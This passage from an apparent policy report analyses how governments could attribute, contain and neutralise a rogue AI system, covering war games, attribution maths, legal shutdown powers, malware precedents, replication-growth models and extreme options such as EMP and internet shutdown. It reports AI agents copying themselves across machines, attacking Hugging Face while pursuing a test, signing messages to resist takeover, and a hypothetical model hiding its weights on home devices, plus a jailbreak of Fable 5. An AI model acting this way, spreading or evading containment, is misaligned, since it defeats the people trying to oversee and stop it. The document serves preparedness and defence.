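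In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government and another blamed activists. One player wanted to "jump the gun" and accuse Russia publicly. Others asked how they could persuade allies to support retaliation without proof. In the China game, the confrontation over Taiwan seemed to reduce doubts about who had poisoned the water. If rogue AI agents damaged American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan, officials might wrongly blame China because of the timing.

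Most players in all three games also said that the attacker's intent didn't matter. One cared more about "changing their risk calculus". That view is defensible when a state has attacked, but retaliation cannot deter software that nobody controls. By contrast, RAND's players wanted to know whether the attack had been an accident.

In 2026, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran exercises on a milder scenario for 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, to carry out large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn, an open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the officials could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

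The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and afterwards asked for pre-agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis. They also depended on the developer's own account of the model's risks. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries, which resembles RAND's China problem on a smaller scale. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games describes similar delays. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, players facing a Chinese campaign of propaganda, hacking and physical attacks struggled to attribute it and choose a response in time.

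AI companies are rehearsing too. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others privately work through scenarios in which a rogue AI attacks banks, telecommunications, power or water. If they rehearse without the government, nobody practises comparing records, which is how the Hugging Face case was solved. Some joint exercises do exist. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* has twice brought companies and foreign partners together to practise cooperating in AI security incidents. In April 2026, the US Army invited 14 security executives to an exercise at the Pentagon, but its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused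 on cyber defense* (2026).

### Choosing under uncertainty

A simple calculation can show when no-regret measures are the best choice. The table gives each response two invented losses, one for an attack by a state and one for an attack by a rogue AI. The expected loss of a response is the sum of its two losses, each multiplied by the probability of that type of attacker.

| Response | Loss if a state attacked | Loss if an AI did | Expected loss at a 10% chance of a state attack | At 50% | At 90% |
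|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the suspected state | 20 | 90 | 83 | 55 | 27 |
| Cooperate with it | 80 | 20 | 26 | 50 | 74 |
| No-regret measures only | 40 | 35 | 35.5 | 37.5 | 39.5 |

No-regret measures are never the best response to a known attacker, but they avoid disaster whoever the attacker is. If p is the probability of a state attack, the expected losses are 90 − 70p for confronting, 20 + 60p for cooperating and 35 + 5p for no-regret measures. No-regret measures therefore have the lowest expected loss when p is between about 27% and 73%. The government should cooperate if p is below that range and confront if it is above.

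Changing one assumption can move an estimate across this range. The analyst in the earlier invented example put the chance of a state attack at 16% under one assumption about imitation and 79% under another, so the same evidence would lead her to recommend cooperation in the first case and confrontation in the second. (The remaining probability includes criminals, but RAND's players would have wanted China's help against terrorists too, so criminals can share the AI column.) With an intermediate likelihood of 0.03, the chance of a state attack is 36%, and she would recommend no-regret measures. An analyst who cannot choose between the assumptions also has good reason to recommend no-regret measures.

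The range also depends on the losses. If wrongly confronting a nuclear power carried a loss of 150 instead of 90, the government should not confront it until the probability reached about 85%. If no-regret measures worked less well, so that each of their losses was 15 points higher, they would not be the best choice at any probability, and the government would have to gamble on one explanation. The missing capabilities matter because being able to isolate the right data centres and restore hospitals from backups gives a government a tolerable option while it waits, which it may otherwise lack.

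### What faster attribution is worth, and what waiting costs

If the government knew for certain who had attacked, it could choose the right response and would lose 20 whoever the attacker was. Without that knowledge, its best choice at even odds has an expected loss of 37.5, so certainty would save 17.5. Certainty would save less if officials were already fairly sure who had attacked. At a 10% chance of a state attack, for example, it would save only 6.

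Partial answers are worth little. Suppose the odds are even and an investigation names the right culprit 80% of the time. The government would follow its verdict and expect to lose 33. That is 4.5 less than without the investigation, or about a quarter of the reduction certainty would bring. An investigation that is right 70% of the time would not reduce the expected loss at all, because the probability of either culprit would move only to 70% or 30%, and no-regret measures would still be best. Spending on attribution could therefore have little effect until the results are good enough to change a decision.

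The table leaves out time by treating the decision as one the government makes only once. A real government can start with no-regret measures and change course when it learns more, but the right response then arrives late and does less good. If each day of delay removes 2.5 points from the benefit, certainty on the third day would still save 10 of the original 17.5 points. On the seventh day, when RAND's players got their answer, it would save nothing.

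In practice, the harm from waiting would probably not grow at a steady rate. In the Palisade tests, an agent could copy itself to another machine in less than an hour, so agents that found enough suitable servers could spread widely in a week. Cooperation with China would be most useful early, while there were few copies to remove. If a state was responsible, it might read a long silence as weakness, which worried the players in the CSIS game about Russia. Waiting can also damage the investigation, because companies delete old logs.

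RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about a war game on infrastructure attacks, also argues against waiting. Its presenters warn that officials may not know at first whether failures are deliberate or coincidental, and that a federal government that waits will be at a disadvantage. They recommend deciding in advance who has the authority to act.

Some responses would not be ready on the first day. The cyber experts in the CSIS games told their frustrated colleagues that operations against Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. Until such options are ready, a government can wait for better evidence without delaying their use. It could prepare to confront a state while also preparing to cooperate with it, provided that its preparations for confrontation did not become visible enough to rule out cooperation.

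## Containing the system within a country's reach

Containment means stopping a rogue system from acting further or spreading to more machines. Within one country, the measures range from ending a process at the developer to cutting a region off from the internet. The narrower measures do little harm to bystanders, but responders must know exactly where the system is. They need to know much less to cut off a region, though doing so hurts everyone in it. RAND's players wanted to isolate compromised data centres whoever the attacker was, but they doubted that the government could carry out a larger shutdown.

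| Measure | Who can order it | How fast it works | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model at its developer | The developer | Minutes | Other work that uses the model, including customers' work if the model is public |
| Cancel credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a cloud provider or an employer | Minutes for each service | Legitimate programs that use the same key |
| Isolate a data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every other customer in the building |
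| Patch the flaw | The software's maker writes the patch and each owner installs it | Days to months | Services that have to restart |
| Block traffic | Internet providers and domain registries, sometimes under a court order | Hours to days | Innocent sites at the same addresses |
| Seize servers | Police with a warrant | Hours to weeks | Other tenants' data and services |
| Disconnect infrastructure | The owners, or a government with emergency powers | Hours | Payments, hospitals and the responders' own communications |

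The times are rough, and they assume that someone has already found the right target. In the incidents of July 2026, that took days.

Having the developer shut the model down is by far the best option when possible. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. This fails when the developer doesn't realise it should act, as when OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that a misbehaving run could continue. It also doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

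Cancelling credentials fails if the agent has others that responders don't know about. Some services also keep sessions open after a password changes, so responders have to end those sessions too.

An operator can isolate a data centre by shutting down its outside links, which leaves the machines running and preserves the evidence in their memory. Cutting the electricity is a poor substitute because data centres have backup batteries and generators. Neither method contains the system if a copy is already outside the data centre.

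Patching protects only the machines whose owners install the patch. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act quickly. In January 2024, it gave them about two days to disconnect Ivanti remote-access products that hackers were exploiting. It has no such authority over a private hospital. A patch also doesn't stop an agent that logs in with a stolen password, or one that finds a new flaw for each target, as Guan and colleagues' test worm did.

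Blocking works against an intruder that uses a few known addresses, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face relayed their traffic through ordinary public web services, which most companies could not block without halting their own business.

Police can seize a server or take control of it in place. Since December 2016, US federal judges have been able to issue a single warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, and the FBI has used such warrants to delete malware from computers whose owners didn't know it was there. These warrants don't apply to servers abroad.

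Disconnecting a whole country is possible, at least for some governments. In January 2011, Egypt's government told internet providers to shut down, and nearly all the country's connections were gone within hours. The shutdown lasted five days, and the OECD put the direct cost at no less than $90 million. Egypt had only a handful of providers to call, whereas the United States has thousands. A US law of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, but no president has used it against the internet. A disconnected copy can also keep running on its own machine and resume contact when the network returns. (Shutting down the internet worldwide is beyond any one country's reach.)

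### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government got a leading model switched off within hours, though it was not responding to a rogue system and did not technically order a shutdown.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. It required an individual licence for any export or transfer of the models "until further notice", according to a copy seen by Bloomberg and quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter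 to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted all the controls. Access resumed the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

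According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

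The department acted through an "is informed" letter. Such a letter binds one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires, and the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that these letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). In an emergency, a government would value being able to act immediately and without those approvals.

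The legal basis is doubtful, though. People who use Fable 5 remotely receive answers but not the model, and the department said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program does not count as an export under the regulations, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the original code from it.

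No court has settled the point. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued the US government on 23 June (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It dropped the case soon after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If so, the order removed very little danger. Anthropic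 ran those tests itself, but outsiders with access to the older models could repeat most of them.

The order has a serious gap as a way of containing a rogue system, because it restricted who could use the model but not whether the model could run. Anthropic could have obeyed it while American staff kept an agent running internally. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a similar order would not necessarily have stopped them. The order also took a useful tool from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the models weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. During an attack, victims might be relying on the model the government disables.

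The department may not need to send many more such letters. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal", and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. This informal pressure works on a company that wants the government's goodwill. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch leading models on and off, Congress must write proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute.

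### Powers in Europe and China

The European Union has the statute that Rozenshtein finds missing in the United States, but its powers also concern products on sale. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission may also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to its *Article 93*. Its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

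A request followed by a dialogue is slow for an emergency. The draft procedural rules would have let the Commission act faster by keeping a model off the market on grounds of urgency before opening formal proceedings, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes this as a power to act by decision rather than by request. The adopted rules, which took effect on 10 August, cover evaluations and proceedings that may end in fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Unless they kept the urgent power, the Commission would have to fall back on Article 93. Either way, withdrawing a model from the market does not stop a developer's internal agent, which was never on the market.

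China's approach to AI incidents builds on its general emergency management system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The authorities have used this system for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that sort incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories and four severity levels.

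The guidelines tell companies what to prepare, but Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI incidents underdeveloped. The government's power to act is much clearer. China's Cybersecurity Law allows it, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict communications in a chosen region after a major security incident. Even before the law existed, the government cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after the riots of July 2009. A Chinese official could probably isolate a province faster than an American one could isolate a state, but someone would still have to identify which province to isolate.

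### Containment and neutralisation

Gruetzemacher's framework matches measures like these to types of incident. It first distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Only the first kind calls for a response plan, because no response to the second would work. Governments can still prepare for the second kind by making it less likely, for example by requiring robots to refuse commands that lack a cryptographic authorisation, or by fitting power plants with physical switches that only people can operate. With such measures in place, regaining control might be extremely costly in an incident where it would otherwise have been impossible.

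The response to a damaging incident has two steps. Containment deprives the system of what it needs to operate, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat, so that responders can reconnect everything without restarting the incident. Stopping a system does not prove that it has been removed. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when restrictions seem to be easing. He concedes that a model running this way might be extremely slow, and nobody has demonstrated it.

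He divides containment measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks and recalling robots. Class 2 means shutting down power and production over wide areas, and could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve Class 2 for a threat to human control, and would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

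Responders should use these classes differently depending on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. Automatic cut-offs for accidents resemble the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Operators can install the cut-offs in advance and reset them quickly, and Gruetzemacher wants them built so that a broken cut-off disconnects the system. Against an adversarial system, officials would authorise each step deliberately and keep it in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

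How hard an adversarial system is to contain depends on its ability and how widely it has established itself. A very capable system that has only just escaped may still depend on a few machines that responders can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this short period the "self-exfiltration window". It is the best time to use narrow measures. He also thinks that a system which has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached many, so officials should not expect to deal with one, then two, then three.

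The framework has some weaknesses as a guide to action. It sets aside detection and verification, which officials need in order to choose a class. The distinction between accidental and adversarial is also hard to apply. The agents at Hugging Face were working to pass a test, apparently not to escape human control, but they kept finding new routes, as an adversary would. The classes also don't fit the definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher limits to cases that are extremely costly or impossible to reverse. Class 0 includes events that a developer can easily stop alone. Every incident disclosed in 2026 belongs in that class, so the more severe classes are based on argument rather than on disclosed incidents.

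### Conficker and Coreflood

The closest precedents come from ordinary malware. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used about four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB sticks.

Each infected computer generated 250 domain names a day and looked for instructions at those addresses. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the names, and a coalition of companies, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked them before the worm's makers could use them. The makers responded within weeks with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them national ones such as .uk. The coalition then had to seek cooperation from registries worldwide, and largely got it. The makers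 also added a way for infected machines to pass updates directly to one another.

The response contained Conficker but did little to neutralise it. The coalition kept the makers from using their network much, but it had no authority to clean other people's computers. Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million machines in late 2011.

In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the US government seize the five servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords, and run a substitute server. When an infected machine contacted it, the substitute replied with a command to stop the program. Daily contacts from American machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in nine days. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The FBI asked owners for written consent before removing the program permanently.

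A self-copying AI agent might be harder to stop than Coreflood, which took commands from any server that answered at the right address. Conficker was harder to take over because it accepted only updates that its makers had cryptographically signed, and some of OpenAI's agents began signing their messages within a week of discovering their message board. Conficker's makers took weeks to change their method of contact, whereas an agent could move to a new meeting place in hours and choose a site that no government wants to block. It might also have no commander, in which case seizing a control server would achieve nothing.

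An agent is an easier target in other ways. Conficker was small enough to fit on a floppy disk and ran on almost any Windows computer. The Qwen model that Palisade's agents copied is tens of thousands of times larger and needs specialised chips, so far fewer computers can run it. An agent also acts on what it reads, so defenders may be able to mislead it with false documents and decoy passwords.

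### How fast copies could multiply

Responders would have to work quickly if the system kept copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours and nobody interfered, 1,000 copies would become 4,000 after one day, 16,000 after two and 64,000 after three. The 12-hour doubling time is an invented figure. It is much longer than the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report for a single replication, to allow for the time an agent needs to find a suitable machine.

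Suppose responders remove a share r of the copies at the end of each day. A population of N grows to 4N during the day, and 4N(1 − r) copies remain after the removal. The population shrinks only if 4(1 − r) is less than 1, which requires removing more than 75% of the copies every day. If responders removed 70%, the population would still grow by 20% a day.

| Share removed each day | Days to get from 1,000 copies to fewer than one | Days to get from 64,000 copies to fewer than one |
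|---|---|---|
| 70% | Never | Never |
| 80% | 31 | 50 |
| 90% | 8 | 13 |
| 95% | 5 | 7 |

Waiting three days before starting therefore adds 19 days of work at a removal rate of 80%, but only two at 95%.

Responders can also slow the copying. If patches and cancelled credentials stretched the doubling time to 24 hours, responders would need to remove a little over 50% of the copies a day for the number to fall. At a doubling time of three days, they would need to remove about 21%. The Coreflood operation achieved roughly that rate, with an eightfold fall in nine days, but it had a court order, control of the servers and a program that stopped on command. The same rate of removal would fall far short if the copies doubled every 12 hours.

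Scarce hardware would eventually slow the growth even if responders did nothing. Suppose the agents can reach only 10,000 machines with suitable chips, and each machine holds one copy. As the machines fill up, a growing share of copying attempts reach machines that already hold a copy. The standard equation for this is dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of copies, g the growth rate when machines are plentiful and K the number of machines. Starting from 1,000 copies with the same initial doubling time, the population reaches about 3,100 after one day, 6,400 after two and 8,800 after three. With unlimited machines, it would reach 64,000 after three days.

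This ceiling limits the damage but doesn't remove the copies. If each copy had a 50% chance of removal every day and the cleaned machines stayed vulnerable, the population would settle at 5,000, because the copies would retake machines as fast as responders cleaned them. Responders would still need to remove more than 75% a day to eliminate the population. They would do better to patch or disconnect each machine as they clean it, which lowers K by leaving fewer machines to retake. The large cloud companies could do this quickly for the chips they own, and their billing records would help them find the affected customers.

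The real-world value of K is unknown and depends partly on the model. A model as small as Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the Palisade tests, runs on many more machines than a large one, so a shortage of powerful hardware might do little to limit its spread.

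## Measures of global reach and military force

Once a rogue system has spread to many countries, a government that wants to stop every copy must persuade other governments to help or act inside their territory itself. An American warrant doesn't cover a server in Brazil, and isolating a Chinese province doesn't stop a copy in Germany. Nobody has tried to stop an AI system across borders, so the evidence comes from nuclear tests, network failures and operations against ordinary malware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

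Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND who also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, wrote the most detailed study of the extreme options, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. In the study, he examines high-altitude nuclear explosions, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent after the rogue system. He assumes that the system has spread worldwide or soon will, and that officials have concluded it threatens an imminent catastrophe. He chose options that the United States might carry out quickly and alone, so he left out conventional strikes and microwave weapons, which he thought would be hard to extend worldwide.

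### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes more than about 30 kilometres up can damage electronics far below it without its blast reaching the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022) explains the mechanism. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. As these electrons move through the Earth's magnetic field, they give off a very short, powerful radio pulse called E1. Wires on the ground act as antennas and carry the surge into whatever they connect to. A weaker pulse, E2, resembles lightning. The slowest pulse, E3, comes from the disturbance of the magnetic field. It drives currents through long power lines, and these currents can damage large transformers.

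Vermeer would use E1 to destroy the computers on which the AI depends. He takes most of his figures from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study of the threat to the US power grid. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long and could destroy a small component. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut this to 50 volts. Many data centres have a similar construction, and modern electronics often have some protection against static discharge. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much equipment would fail unless someone sets off a real explosion.

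Coverage is another difficulty. The weapon must explode below about 100 kilometres to produce peak fields on the ground. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. A more powerful weapon would not help much, because the peak field hardly increases above a certain yield. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and Vermeer says it is unknown how much.

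A higher explosion reaches further but has a weaker effect. On 9 July 1962, the United States' Starfish Prime test exploded a 1.45-megaton weapon about 250 miles (400 kilometres) above the Pacific. In Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away, the pulse put out some 300 streetlights and cut telephone links from the island of Kauai. The horizon from that height is about 2,200 kilometres away, so the weapon had roughly 15 million square kilometres in its line of sight, the same area as in Vermeer's example. Yet most of Hawaii's lights stayed on. Modern chips are more delicate than the equipment of 1962, so the same test today might do more damage. It would also endanger other countries' satellites. Boatman (2022), in *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test*, reports that Starfish Prime damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

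People would be harmed mainly by the loss of electricity, and experts disagree about how bad that loss would be. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found that E3 alone could collapse the grid across several states or more, but found no nationwide collapse in any scenario it examined. Its 2019 study does not support predictions of a national blackout lasting months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. EDTF (2019), a US Air Force task force on electromagnetic threats, replies that EPRI's tests understate how many of the grid's protective relays would fail, and that several explosions would do more damage than one. One of EPRI's own experts also cautions, in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, that the institute had studied only the transmission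 system, whereas a pulse "would hit everything".

The weapon is unattractive against an AI whichever side is right. If EPRI is right, much of the grid would survive, and so would many of the machines running the AI. If its critics are right, the attack might cut power to the AI, but it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Vermeer says the attack makes sense only if it harms the AI's ability to threaten people more than it harms people's ability to respond. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover before people do.

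The United States has enough warheads for 150 explosions, though it may not have enough that are designed and mounted for this purpose. It would also need other nuclear powers to believe that the launches were not the start of a nuclear war. If officials knew which few data centres to hit, they could use far fewer weapons, but they could also cut power to those sites instead. It is hard to find a case in which the nuclear option is both effective and necessary.

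### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to keep copies of a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. The internet can't be turned off from one place, so Vermeer considers three places where a government could interfere with it.

The most thorough method uses the border gateway protocol (BGP), through which networks announce which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, traffic can no longer reach it. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in October 2021. Its services were unreachable for about six hours, and the failure also disabled the tools its engineers needed to fix it. Disconnecting nearly the whole internet this way would require all the largest "Tier 1" carriers to withdraw their routes at about the same time. No official list of these carriers exists, and most are probably outside the United States. Other networks' monitoring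 systems might also treat the withdrawals as a fault and automatically reverse them.

A newer version of the protocol, BGPSec, relies on cryptographic certificates, so whoever controlled the certificates could cut off a network by revoking its certificate. But few networks use BGPSec. In a small 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tested it.

The domain name system (DNS) is an easier target. It translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, starting from 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The 13 "servers" are groups of machines, nearly 2,000 altogether, so the operators would have to shut down machines all over the world. Other computers keep temporary copies of the records, but Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about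 a day.

Unfortunately, this mostly stops people. An AI agent can store the numerical addresses it needs and never look up a name.

The remaining method is to disconnect cables. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and certain groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. However, large companies have private links that bypass the exchanges, and satellites would still work. The job would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites in countries that had agreed to help.

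All these methods leave the copies running on the machines that host them. Responders would then have to remove the copies without the internet, while shops could not take card payments and hospitals could not reach their records.

The growth calculation from the previous section shows when this might be worthwhile. If copies double every 12 hours and responders remove 70% a day, the population grows by 20% a day. Suppose a partial shutdown stretches the doubling time to six days. Without removals, the population would now grow by only about 12% a day, so removing 11% a day would be just enough to shrink it. If they could still manage 20%, it would fall by about 10% a day. But if they could no longer share addresses or send patches, and their removal rate dropped to 5%, it would grow by about 7% a day. The shutdown would have bought time at enormous cost without ending the incident. (The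 rates are invented, and nobody knows how far a shutdown would slow either side.)

Governments could improve these odds in advance by giving responders radios, printed contact lists and private networks that don't depend on the public internet. Vermeer also points out that a shutdown without such preparation would do much more economic and human harm.

### Sending AI after the rogue system

Vermeer's third option is to release software that spreads through the same machines as the rogue AI. He describes two kinds, and neither exists in the form he has in mind.

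"Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue system. In the growth equation used earlier, this lowers K, the number of machines available to it. The machines' owners would lose the same processing power, so replacing a rogue AI with vermin on a hospital's server would not make the server any more useful to the hospital.

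"Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue system and delete it. This would do less harm to the owners if it worked, but it is harder to build. The hunter would have to break into machines that the rogue system might already have patched against intruders, and then defeat an opponent that adapts. Vermeer doubts whether people could make it capable enough to win while keeping it under control. Restrictions that protect people from the hunter, such as requiring approval before each deletion, would also slow it down. But the hunter's operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it could steal.

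Even a simple program written to clean up other people's computers can cause trouble. In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through Windows computers, someone released a second worm, Welchia, that deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin a similar off switch, but he notes that a rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them.

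He considers AI tools more likely to work than his other two options, though not necessarily likely to work. They are also the most likely to leave responders with a second rogue system. A government might reduce that risk by giving the tool one narrow task, such as recognising and deleting a particular file of weights. A small program could do that without a capable AI, at least until the rogue system learned to disguise the file.

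### Cyber operations in foreign networks

A military or police force can also break into particular machines abroad, which requires knowing where they are but affects far fewer bystanders. French police did something close to this in 2019, after finding that the server controlling Retadup, a worm used mainly to mine cryptocurrency, was in France. They replaced the server with their own and used it to tell the infected machines to delete the worm. They cleaned more than 850,000 computers this way, mostly in Latin America, without asking each owner.

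The operation against Retadup worked well, but anyone who controlled the server could control Retadup. A year later, US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Trickbot, a criminal network of over a million hijacked computers, by sending the computers false settings that cut them off from their controllers. The criminals, who had backups and wanted their network back, soon restored contact. A rogue agent might do much the same.

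If an agent accepted no outside commands, operators would have to break into each machine separately. They could automate this, but the more freedom they gave the software, the more it would resemble hunter/killer AI. Gaining access can also take weeks, so a military that waited for the crisis before looking for a way in would be late. If the host government agreed to help, its own technicians could usually reach the machine faster than the operators could.

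### Drones, robots and data centres

Players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues wanted plans for neutralising dangerous drones and robots. The right method depends on where the software controlling the machine runs. If an agent steers a drone by radio from a data centre, soldiers can jam the signal, but jamming does little against a drone that navigates with its own cameras and onboard software.

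Microwave weapons attack the electronics, so they can stop both types. In trials announced in 2025, a British radio-wave weapon with a range of up to a kilometre brought down swarms of drones. These weapons can protect a power station or an airport, but a country would need an impractical number to cover its whole territory. The manufacturer may be able to stop all its machines at once through its update service, unless the agent has taken over that service. Responders can also switch off charging stations. Most small electric drones fly for less than an hour on a charge, so this could ground them quickly, but it would also prevent electric ambulances from charging there.

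A conventional strike on a data centre would destroy many of the machines inside, but not copies of the agent elsewhere. It would also destroy the logs responders would need to trace those copies. It would cut off every other customer of the site and might kill staff. An agent that can copy itself in under an hour could move to another suitable machine while a government was still choosing its target. Hitting the power supply instead would spare the logs, but generators might keep the site running for days.

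A strike makes the most sense when responders know that the only copies of the AI are in one place and nobody there can or will turn them off. If the host government is willing to help, it can send police or engineers to disconnect the building, though a strike might still be useful if hijacked robots kept the engineers out. If the host refuses, the attacker would be bombing a country over a system that the country may not believe is dangerous. Small groups of officials could easily persuade themselves to do this during a crisis, because militaries already know how to carry out strikes.

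### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known proposal to use many of the same weapons earlier, before any system has escaped. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They consider a state that sees a rival trying to build an AI far more capable than people. The rival might come to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either risk gives the state a reason to disable the project "before it nears completion". It might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because each side expects this, neither races ahead. They argue that this deterrence is already the default, since AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.

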